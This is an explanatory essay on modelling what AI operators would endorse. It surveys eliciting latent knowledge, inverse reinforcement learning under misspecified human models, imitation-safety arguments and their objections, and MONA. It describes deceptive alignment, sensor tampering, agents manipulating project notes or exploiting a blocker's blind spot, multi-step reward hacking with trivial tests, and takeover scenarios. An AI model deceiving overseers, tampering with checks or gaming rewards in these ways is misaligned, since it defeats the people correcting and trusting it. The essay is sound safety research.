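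The misinformed user is wide awake but wrongly believes that the colleague finished the work last month. Learning the truth would change their mind, but an hour's thought wouldn't. A model of what this user would endorse therefore has to predict an answer that they have never given and would currently dispute.

Over several sessions, the agent has told the persuaded user that nobody ever goes back to old branches. The user now approves deletions attentively and sincerely. They would still say yes if the developers asked them to think it over, so a model trained on those considered answers would give 0.95. The first condition lowers the figure to 0.02 because it starts from the user's earlier views. Good arguments can still count, because the user would learn any relevant facts behind them under the second condition.

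Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the product. A person might make those purchases because they now want the product, or might be acting against wishes that haven't changed. In their formalism, a system overrides someone's wishes when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves those wishes very badly. They acknowledge that this measure has no natural zero, because a system that fails to make a person perfectly rational would also count as overriding them. Using the user's earlier views as the baseline avoids that difficulty only by stipulation, and it provides no baseline for a user who has worked with the agent from the start and never had an independent view of old branches.

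Suppose the fourth operator's branch also contains a password that anyone with access to the server could read. The operator approves the deletion if they hear about the password first, and refuses if they hear about the colleague first. The models of acts and verdicts can predict both reactions, given the order of the arguments. The model of endorsement gives 0.5, the average over the two orders, even if it has complete information about the operator.

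A developer could instead require the operator to approve whichever order the arguments come in, which is the safer rule for an irreversible deletion. Either rule is hard to check, because an operator who has heard the arguments in one order can't hear them fresh in the other. The developer would have to estimate the effect of order from similar cases or other people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed people's assessments of their own values.

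### What the operator would say and what is true

An operator model may have information that the operator lacks. Suppose the operator believes a branch is no longer in use, but the repository's records show that a colleague saved work to it yesterday. If a developer asks whether the branch is still in use, the model could answer yes, based on the records, or no, because it predicts the operator would say no.

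In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. One model predicts what the building's camera will show after a sequence of actions. People judge the predicted pictures, and the system carries out a sequence whose picture looks good to them. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, since it predicts the resulting picture correctly. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

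The developers can only train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms, so its answers are what people should believe. The human simulator reports what people would believe after watching the video. The two disagree when the video is misleading, which is when the developers need the reporter.

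Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong. A perfect direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Even if the labels had no mistakes, the two would only tie, since both would match all 1,000.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses breaking the tie by rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or change more when the predictor's internal state changes. But a reporter could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person watching the video would consider possible. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful.

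A model of verdicts should be a human simulator, because its job is to predict what the operator will say. A model of endorsement must first translate the facts directly, then simulate how this particular operator would judge the action given those facts. If developers train it only on verdicts, nothing rewards the first step.

### Inferring wishes from choices

Giving the operator the facts still leaves the question of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that tries to infer people's wishes from their behaviour, and it needs a model of how the one leads to the other. In the commonest kind, people usually choose what they favour but sometimes slip. For a yes-or-no request, this gives

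P(approve) = 1/(1 + exp(−*bu*)),

where *u* is how much the operator favours the action over refusing it, and *b* is how reliably they choose. If *b* is zero, they approve half the time whatever they want. If *bu* is 2, they approve 88% of the time, and if it is −2, 12%. Researchers call such choices Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational.

To infer a wish from a record of approvals, one turns the formula round. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so

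*bu* = ln(0.864/0.136) ≈ 1.85.

The record determines only the product of *b* and *u*, so the testers might have favoured the commands strongly and chosen carelessly, or favoured them slightly and chosen with care. In either case, as long as *b* is positive, *u* is positive too, and the formula implies that the testers wanted the dangerous commands to run.

The same formula gives an odd result when applied to plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 61% of the plans the agent shows them, which makes *bu* about 0.45. If *b* were the same for everyone, people would favour a dangerous command four times as strongly as an ordinary plan. The testers and the users are different people, and *b* could well differ between the two tasks. But people seem to read plans more closely, so they presumably choose more reliably about them, which would make *b* higher for plans and *u* even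 lower.

### A second model that fits equally well

Suppose testers read only 13.6% of the prompts, refuse every dangerous command they read, and approve the rest without reading them. They would then approve 86.4% of the dangerous commands, which matches the observed rate, even though they never want a dangerous command to run.

These are the two ends of a range. If testers read a share *r* of the prompts and approve a share *q* of the dangerous commands they read, their overall approval rate is

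(1 − *r*) + *rq*.

Every row below gives 86.4%. The last column applies the standard formula only to the prompts that testers read.

| Share of prompts read | Approval when read | Implied *bu* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4% | 1.85 |
| 50% | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| 27.2% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 13.6% | 0% | no finite value: they always refuse |

The inferred wish changes sign when testers read 27.2% of the prompts. Hiring a hundred times as many testers would make the 86.4% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is right.

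If fatigue caused the rise in approvals during a session, the rise gives some further evidence. If fatigue made people choose less reliably, *b* would fall and the approval rate would move towards 50%. Instead, the rate rose from about 83% to 95%. The reading model explains this easily, because tired people read fewer prompts. The standard formula can explain it only if testers chose more reliably as they went on, or came to want dangerous commands more. The reading model is much more believable, but mainly because of what we already know about people.

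### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is general. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour, including mistakes. A pair of *p* and *R* explains the person if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is everything the person would do in every situation. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer can't help.

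Any reward function can be part of an explanation of the policy π, because the planner might produce π whatever the reward function is. Three explanations of this crude kind are always available.

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | They do what they do, whatever they want |
| Exactly what they do | They always pick the best action |
| To avoid exactly what they do | They always pick the worst action |

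Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that explains the person must contain enough information to reproduce π. The three crude explanations add only a few lines of code to that information, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the wishes and the planner in a sensible account of someone's wishes and biases gives another pair that also fits π. The reversal takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's wishes from their opposites.

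The proofs assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. The claim that the sensible account is longer than the crude ones is only a conjecture, based on how much detail a sensible account needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include such differences.

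The testers' case makes the result harder to dismiss as a philosophical curiosity. The rival explanation there reverses the practical conclusion, and it is an ordinary one, whereas nobody seriously believes that a person always does the opposite of what they want. The result applies when developers want a system to correct the operator's mistakes, because they must then decide which behaviour was a mistake. It doesn't affect an imitator, which only has to predict behaviour.

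People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behaviour.

### When the model of human error is wrong

Any assumption about human error will be somewhat inaccurate. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of someone's errors did far more damage than the errors themselves. In their example, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see a better one at the top. An observer who doesn't know about the short-sightedness and assumes noisy rationality wrongly concludes that the bottom reward is at least nearly as good as the top one.

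Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the noisy-rationality model still identifies the best behaviour exactly when the person takes every available action at least some of the time and takes the best action most often. A wrong value of *b* does no harm, because it changes how strong the person's wishes seem but not their order. If the testers would have endorsed refusing, they fail this condition, because they approved most often. The model could not then recover the right answer, however much data the developer collected.

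Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, like the force on a joystick, even an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. But the proof requires the person's behaviour to differ from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

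For the encouraging result, let θ stand for the person's true wishes, θ′ for the inferred ones, and *c* for a positive constant. Then

E[‖θ′ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/*c*) E[KL(person ‖ model)].

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred wishes. The right side is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction, in the situations the person meets. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The result holds only under a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it never becomes more attractive again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. They also assumed that only one set of wishes fits the data best.

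The divergence in this bound compares the person's actual choices with those the model predicts from the person's *true* wishes. If the testers' true *bu* were −3, the standard formula would predict that they approve 4.7% of dangerous commands. They actually approved 86.4%, so the divergence would be about 2.2. If their true *bu* were the inferred value of 1.85, the formula would fit perfectly and the divergence would be zero. A good fit to the record therefore doesn't show that the bound is small, because calculating the relevant divergence requires already knowing the person's true wishes.

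Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three simulated grids, each with lava to avoid and a lesser reward on the way to the goal. They gave simulated people various degrees of short-sightedness or overconfidence about their control. Small errors in the model of these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected runs from 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a copy of the players' combined behaviour. As they gradually changed their model from a near-perfect player into this copy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

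This is encouraging for anyone who can improve a model of human error step by step. However, the researchers already had the copy, so they could adjust their model directly towards it. The unknown wish was also a single number, the position of the pad, whereas an operator's wishes about an agent's actions have many parts.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object to squared error as a measure because two reward functions with tiny values can be numerically close yet rank every course of action in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions give the same ranking and 1 when they give exactly opposite rankings. They proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including noisy rationality, can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed behaviour deviates even slightly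 from the model. If the model is at all wrong about how much the person discounts the future, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

This can happen when an operator is nearly indifferent. An operator approves 50.25% of the time when *bu* is 0.01 and 49.75% of the time when it is −0.01, so opposite wishes can produce almost identical behaviour. An operator who hardly cares either way might not mind the mistake, but this measure doesn't include the strength of a wish, so the mistake counts as the largest possible. The theorems describe the worst case and involve no data, so they don't conflict with the *Lunar Lander* results. Developers can reasonably expect better models of error to help on average, but those models don't provide a general guarantee.

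### Evidence beyond the clicks

The most direct remedy is to state an assumption about human error and test it where the right answer is clear. The tester study did this by treating every approval of a dangerous command as a mistake. A developer could then use the study's estimate of how many prompts people read to reinterpret other records. For example, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. Assuming they automatically approve whatever they don't read, they refuse 22% of what they read if they read 13.6% of prompts, but only 6% if they read half. These refusal rates are accurate only if the reading rate is, and users working on their own code may read more than testers do.

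People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone who chooses an error model therefore takes a position on what is reasonable, and the operator may not share it.

Deliberated labels, which are careful judgements on a sample of cases, come closest to measuring endorsement. They mostly solve the problem of the tired operator, but the misinformed operator still needs someone to supply the missing fact. Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's proposal that a system attach a report to each action, such as a list of the books a new novel copies from. Training would have to reward informative reports even when they lower the action's rating. Taylor and colleagues don't know what kind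 of report would reveal forms of misconduct that nobody has thought of. The system could also use its report to persuade the operator, so relying on labels made with the report's help means assuming that it is honest and complete.

One advantage of stated policies is that an operator can write them when rested and before a particular command is waiting. Anthropic lets organisations add rules that auto mode should never break, even if a user asks. But people don't always think carefully about the rules they write. Some of the Claude Code users who wrote very broad rules for shell commands probably just wanted the prompts to stop, so their rules may come from the same fatigue as their clicks. Relying on a policy also means assuming that the person who wrote it foresaw the kind of case it now covers.

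A user may approve a deletion because they didn't read the request or because they wanted to clear that folder, and asking for their reasons can show which. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls a bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Knowing how she reached the decision would reveal which she wanted. Reasons also help predict choices in new cases. A user who approved deleting a branch because it was on their own machine may refuse to delete an old branch on the server, while a user who approved because the branch was old may agree. This assumes that people know why they acted and report it honestly. They often fail to notice their own biases, and a user who approved without reading may be embarrassed to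 say so.

Finally, the operator can correct the model, for example by reading a short description of their supposed preferences and changing what is wrong. This catches errors that the developers didn't anticipate, and it doesn't require a complete theory of what the operator wants. But a correction is another verdict, which a tired, misinformed or persuaded operator can get wrong.

The system must also decide how much weight to give a correction. If it has a confident model of the operator's errors, it can treat any correction as one more error. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot which best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. Developers can prevent this by making some corrections binding whatever the model predicts. An instruction to stop could take effect at once, since stopping is usually reversible. Even with the operator's permission,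 the system could delay an irreversible deletion until the operator has seen the colleague's latest work and confirmed the decision.

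## Whether accurate imitation makes a system safe

A system that only imitates its operator doesn't have to work out which of the operator's choices were mistakes. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue from four premises that a very advanced system of this kind would probably not cause human extinction.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
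2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

So such a system very likely wouldn't do this. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict long-term planners and treat imitators more lightly.

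The first premise is weak evidence about what people would do, because nobody has ever had the means to control everyone. The second supports the argument more strongly, but it covers only extinction, and a faithful copy of someone who would become a dictator if they could might become one.

The third premise concerns what an observer could tell after a takeover, but developers measure imitation on ordinary cases. Suppose a copy matches the operator except for a one-in-a-million chance at each step of taking a disastrous action. On a record of the operator's choices, its average log-probability is about 0.000001 lower than a perfect copy's. A distinguisher given equal numbers of thousand-step runs from the operator and the copy would identify the source correctly 50.05% of the time. Over a million steps, though, the copy has a 63% chance of taking the disastrous action at least once.

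Poor scores therefore wouldn't reveal such a flaw, and the argument depends on training not tending to produce one. Cohen and Hutter say that training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from humans, so anyone who predicts a disaster should justify every step leading to it. They restate six attempts to do this in their own words and answer each one.

### Harm that a person might do

A system that perfectly imitates a person can still commit fraud, misread a request or delete a colleague's work if that person would. A perfect imitation of Anthropic's testers would approve most commands that are dangerous.

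Running many copies of a person can also multiply ordinary mistakes. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers running many imitations of people at faster than human speed to stop anyone from building a more dangerous system. If a person causes one serious accident in 10,000 hours of work, a thousand perfect copies working at ten times human speed would cause about one an hour. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so having one check another's work would help less than having a different person check it.

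### A planner inside the predictor

Two of the six objections come from Yudkowsky. The first, from 2008, is that a very good predictor must choose what to attend to and which thoughts to pursue. Some part of it must make those choices with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and its resources, so this part, which Cohen and Hutter call the subagent, would seek that control.

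They reply that the subagent should have no reason to look for a way out of the computer. To plan, it needs a model of what its actions do. In the simpler model, its actions affect only the calculation that produces the next prediction. In a more complicated one, they change the state of a physical computer on Earth and might affect the world in other ways. Both models fit everything the subagent has experienced, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effect until it produces its output. The subagent should therefore favour the simpler model.

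Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model is longer because a planner has to compare actions it never takes. A critic could object that a good predictor of humans already contains a lot of information about Earth, including its computers, so the second model needs no extra length. But a description of what the computer actually does leaves out what would happen if the subagent acted differently, and the second model has to add this.

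This answer is reasonable for a system that makes isolated predictions. But a coding agent reads the results of its earlier commands, so it gets plenty of evidence that its outputs change the world. In that case, the answer depends on the subagent having no goal beyond the accuracy of the current prediction.

Yudkowsky's second objection, from 2023, is that any system able to simulate a human reasoning about means and ends must contain a part that can reason this way, and that part might discover that controlling people is the best means to its end. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is a bit lazy, and that predicting it doesn't require a planner that would use every available resource. They also point out that a planning routine only returns a plan. If an imitator works out which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured, the result is a list of emails in its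 memory. The imitator might then send them because the person would, but Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason for it to carry out any other plan.

### Good behaviour only during training

A planner with a goal of its own would have such a reason. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal, and then pursues that goal later. Their examples were reinforcement learning systems. Hubinger has said that the concern applies to machine learning generally, so Cohen and Hutter construct a version for imitators.

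In this version, a subagent inside the network recognises that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training changes its parameters, and that its outputs will affect the world after deployment. It imitates people perfectly until deployment. This network and an honest imitator get the same training scores, because both give the recorded actions the same probabilities.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a subagent would form. Training favours whatever makes predictions more accurate, and accuracy doesn't depend on what happens after the next parameter update. A planner also doesn't need any belief about which part of the world it is. A language model could get the necessary information from its training text, which contains many descriptions of how developers train language models, but it is unclear whether anything in imitation training would lead a subagent to apply that information to itself.

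They also argue that the subagent couldn't protect itself from training. One part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, and the subagent would only pass on the answer. A fixed rule could do that just as well, so training should gradually convert the subagent's parameters to something more useful. The subagent can only choose whether to endorse the human action, which gives it far too little control to cancel the changes that training makes to a large number of parameters.

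Cohen and Hutter don't consider this conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. The same parameters might both compute the human action and determine whether the system follows it. They expect the second function to fade with disuse. In their analogy, a network learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of an audio recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, it gets worse at identifying artists. But they don't estimate how long the fading would take, and training scores wouldn't show whether it had happened.

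### Is an ideal planner simpler to learn?

Krueger objected in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would". If training favours simple explanations, the system might learn the simpler idea from examples of people doing something competently. It would then plan far better than people do, and might seize control to make sure it succeeds.

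Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit the whole record. An explanation in which people always act like people is simpler than one in which they plan perfectly in a few situations. They also point out that no human on record has taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task.

*Just Imitate Humans?* argues, in a discussion with Krueger, that the record of a person's actions would immediately rule out any explanation in which the person plans without limits, because such a person would have tried to take over the world. To illustrate how fast this could happen with hypothetical numbers, suppose the unlimited planner takes 50 fewer bits to describe than the human-like one. In the usual formal treatment, each bit saved doubles an explanation's initial weight, so the unlimited planner starts with an advantage of about 10¹⁵. Suppose also that the human-like explanation gives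 each recorded action a probability of 0.5 and the unlimited planner gives it 0.01. After ten actions, the evidence favours the human-like explanation by 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, which more than cancels the advantage.

Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was thinking of neural networks, which don't weigh explanations so neatly. A network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the limits on how people plan, and it would be dangerous in between. Developers can largely avoid that danger by letting the system act only after training ends. An imitator that acts while it learns needs another safeguard, such as asking the operator when its candidate models disagree, as Cohen and colleagues proposed.

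### Influences from outside the record

Christiano's 2016 objection concerns a predictor that weighs many explanations of its data. One explanation is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data, hoping to influence somebody's predictor. These beings match human behaviour until a well-timed "mistake" would lead to an AI that serves their interests. A predictor that treated this explanation as plausible would reproduce the mistake. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks only that the argument may be correct for the systems people will actually build.

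The beings would have to find the right data by picking at random among worlds that are important and open to manipulation. Cohen and Hutter point out that a predictor could leave out the beings and assume that the data came directly from such a random pick, which they think is a shorter explanation. They add that if including the beings made the explanation simpler, people should also believe that somebody has been broadcasting their lives to them. The reply seems right to me but not conclusive, because neither side can calculate how long the explanations are.

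Branwen's 2022 short story describes a text-predicting model that comes to treat its own recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues the story. The scenario doesn't require distant beings, and Branwen considers it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor would normally favour the true explanation, that ordinary people wrote the text, unless someone deliberately set up such a story. Even then, they argue, the model would be copying a human author who doesn't know how to take over the world, so it would describe a takeover without achieving one. This argument doesn't rule out lesser harm, because human authors do know commands that wipe a disk, and a coding agent that continued the story could run one.

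### The alien actress

Yudkowsky has also compared predictors to actors. In his post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that a language model learns to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. Someone who knew you well enough to predict your next mistake could play you convincingly and still be much more capable than you. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, calls such a performer an alien actress.

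The argument relies on the difference between producing a sample and scoring a prediction. A simulation of the operator produces a realistic answer in a single run, but training scores a model by the probability it gave to the operator's actual answer. To estimate that probability from a simulation alone, the developer would have to run it many times and count how often the answer appeared. If the answer has probability *p*, an estimate with a standard error of 10% of *p* takes about 100(1 − *p*)/*p* runs.

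| Probability of the operator's actual answer | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1, because the operator is fully predictable | 1 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| One in a million | About 100 million |

Predicting the next part of an answer is harder still. To predict the eleventh word of a message in this way, the developer would keep only the runs whose first ten words matched. If each of those words had a one-in-ten chance of matching, the developer would keep only one run in ten billion.

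A model that scores well therefore needs to find the probabilities with less computation, which may take more intelligence than the operator has. Wyeth accepts this argument and concludes that training might produce a powerful optimiser instead of a simulation of the person, so developers can't assume it will behave like the person in new situations. He is unsure whether it would have any long-term goals beyond prediction.

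Replying to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano agreed that a predictor could become much smarter than a human in the limit. He expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so he considered it an empirical question whether earlier systems do their most useful thinking to predict what people would say or by predicting it. A developer can test this by asking a model how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the story. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning.

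Knowing that a perfect score is hard to achieve is also little help in judging a system that falls far short of one. A comment on the post gives the example of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional dialogue about whether imitation can be safe if the imitator is like an actress playing a role. An optimist says it doesn't matter whether an actress playing a drunk is really drunk, as long as she stays in character. For some tasks, predicting the answers is the same as producing them. For example, a network trained to add hours on a clock face does learn to add them. The pessimist replies that a con man may repay $5 because he hopes to borrow more, so good behaviour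 under observation doesn't show what someone is aiming for.

They also discuss a game-playing system trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. When the coin was elsewhere, the system still went right. The optimist notes that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixes this. The pessimist asks whether anyone would have predicted the failure beforehand. The question also applies to operator models, because a developer whose log contains only deletions on the user's own machine has to think of the shared server before adding examples of deletions there.

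### Making the person easier to predict

The first row of the table suggests Wyeth's answer to the actress argument. If the operator's action is certain given what the model knows, predicting it takes no more work than simulating it. Wyeth proposes giving the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity and other bodily signals so that real people come closer to this case. If the recordings raised the probability of the actual answer from 0.01 to 0.9, the number of runs needed would fall from 9,900 to about 11.

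An imitator given fresh recordings might learn only to detect a choice the person had already made. Wyeth would supply older and older recordings as training continued, so that the imitator had to reproduce more of the person's thinking. He would also train the imitator from scratch, so that it didn't start out much more intelligent than the person. He doubts that fine-tuning a large existing model would produce a copy that behaves properly in new situations, and he expects prompting to be worse. Since prompting and fine-tuning are the cheapest ways to build an operator model, his doubts apply to most of the models a developer could build today.

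Wyeth considers the outside world the biggest obstacle. The recordings and other inputs have to contain everything external that affects the person's next action, or the imitator will have to predict the outside world too. For example, if a colleague might phone while the operator is deciding about a branch, the imitator has to predict the call. Training would therefore need a very carefully controlled environment, and Wyeth doesn't know how hard it would be to build one.

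He is also less optimistic than Cohen and Hutter about ordinary imitation learning. He suspects it isn't safe by default with very large networks, and notes that Cohen has since become more pessimistic about how imitators generalise. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* reports that reinforcement learning can go wrong even when developers constrain the system to stay close to an imitator's behaviour.

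Commenters on Wyeth's post worried that some of the people copied might be manipulative or cruel, and that a copy running much faster than its original might come to want different things. Wyeth suggested copying more than ten people once developers have tested the technology well, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the other copies could restrain a bad one. He also finds it hard to imagine a copy of himself wanting to kill him. He may be right about his own copy, but that says little about a copy of an operator whose values nobody has checked.

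### The cost of modelling a person

Another objection is that a safe imitator may be built too late to be useful. A commenter in *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that an accurate copy of a person is much harder to build than a system that is merely good at its task. The copy needs a lot of data about people, and it may have to reproduce biases and memories that have nothing to do with the work. A system that pursues a goal can ignore those details, just as a chess program can beat every human player without modelling any of them.

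The thread's author replied that a goal-directed system operating among people also has to model them, and that it would need a good model of how people would resist in order to take over the world. Such a system also has to consider many possible plans, while an imitator only has to predict people in the situations they actually face. An imitator that missed a few quirks would probably still be safe. On this view, a system that can imitate people becomes possible at about the same time as one that can model them well enough to defeat them, so careful developers would need only a modest lead.

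The commenter answered that a dangerous system might need only a rough idea of human values, enough to know that people would oppose it. An imitator has to get those values approximately right to be safe. I find the commenter more persuasive on tasks that need little human judgement, such as designing an engine. The thread's author has a better case on approvals, where the task is to predict a person's judgement.

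Limited resources also affect the fourth premise. If developers can't make a close copy with what they have, they get an approximate one, and Christiano's block-stacking robot shows that even the closest available copy of a skilled person may always fail at the task.

Even a close copy may be too limited or too expensive to compete. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), imitation has many of the safety benefits of predicting humans, but there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it copies. The paper favours models that predict what people would produce under conditions that haven't occurred yet. These models could exceed any human in the training data, though not what some conceivable human could do. Wyeth expects faithful copies to cost more than other systems of equal ability, by a margin that probably grows with ability. A company that uses them could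 therefore lose to one that doesn't.

### Copying someone who keeps learning

People learn as they work, but developers usually stop changing a model's parameters once training is over. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a model with fixed parameters can't imitate the changes that months of learning make in a person. In his thought experiment, which nobody has run in practice, developers train a language model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject. A person could master the textbooks in weeks or months. Byrnes predicts that the model could never build on them, because it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar material afresh for each token, using a fixed number of layers.

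One commenter replied that the model could write itself notes. Byrnes answered that notes would just add more pages to the textbook, and a reader who hasn't learned the basics would understand them no better than the rest. The commenter thought that further training might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and that much useful research needs few new concepts.

If Byrnes is right, developers who want a copy that keeps learning have to add a procedure that keeps changing its parameters. The copy's later behaviour then depends partly on that procedure, but Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only the imitation. The problem is often easier for operator models, because a developer can put what the user has learned in the prompt, such as the fact that a colleague still needs an old branch. But if a year of incidents has changed how the user judges risk, a short note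 may not capture the change, and the developer may have to retrain the model on the user's recent decisions.

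## Choosing actions that score well with the model

An imitator samples each action from the probabilities its model gives for the operator's choices, so it rarely does what the operator would rarely do. A developer can also use an operator model to score actions. The agent generates many possible actions, the model predicts how the operator would judge each one, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The safety argument for pure imitation doesn't apply to this method, because the highest-scoring action may be one the operator would never have taken.

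### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose an agent generates 1,000 possible commands for cleaning up a repository, and the operator would refuse 20 of them. The model usually scores these 20 low, but each has an independent 5% chance of scoring higher than every acceptable command. On average, one of the 20 will do so.

An agent that takes the top-scoring command picks an overrated one whenever the list contains one, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). An agent that chose at random would pick one 0.1% of the time. A test on randomly chosen commands wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would show a false-negative rate of only about 5%.

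Graded scores have the same weakness. Suppose the candidates' true values and the model's errors follow bell curves of equal width, and the average error is zero. The top score among 1,000 candidates is then about 4.6 standard deviations of true value above the mean, but half of that is error. The search still helps, because the chosen action is about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. If the model's errors are occasionally enormous, the top score may be nearly all error.

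Coding agents already do a weak form of this search when they try another action after one is blocked. At the 17% miss rate Anthropic published for overeager actions, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three independent unauthorised attempts gets through. But real attempts aren't independent, and a blocked agent usually looks for a safer route. Training against a model's verdicts is a much stronger search, as the *Road Runner* agent showed when it found the Blocker's blind spot.

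A more capable search can make the problem worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that a better video-game player may be less likely to win as its programmers intended, because it is better at finding glitches that raise the score. They wanted systems that stop once they have achieved a goal fairly well. In quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, the agent ranks the actions a trusted policy might take and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. If that policy would choose each of the 1,000 commands equally often, the chance of picking a particular overrated command rises from 0.1% to at most 1%. Another option is to lower the scores of unfamiliar actions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this kind of pessimism can work better than picking the top-scoring action, though the proof covers only a deliberately simplified setting.

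### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's approval-directed agent searches for the action with the highest predicted endorsement. It rates each action separately, which removes one motive for manipulation. Suppose an agent could edit a project's notes to make active branches look abandoned, then propose deleting them. If it maximises total approval over the whole job, it might make the edit to get a higher rating for the deletion. An approval-directed agent makes the edit only if it expects the overseer to approve of the edit itself. It can still choose a bad action if the model overrates that action.

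### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses actions for their effect on the total reward of the task. A MONA agent chooses each action to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *A* is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, provided the overseer expects each step to be useful.

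MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes two or more steps that together earn a high reward in an undesired way. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a bad action look good to a human rater.

In their first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automated judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so trivial code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA gave a lower reward but better programs.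 The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

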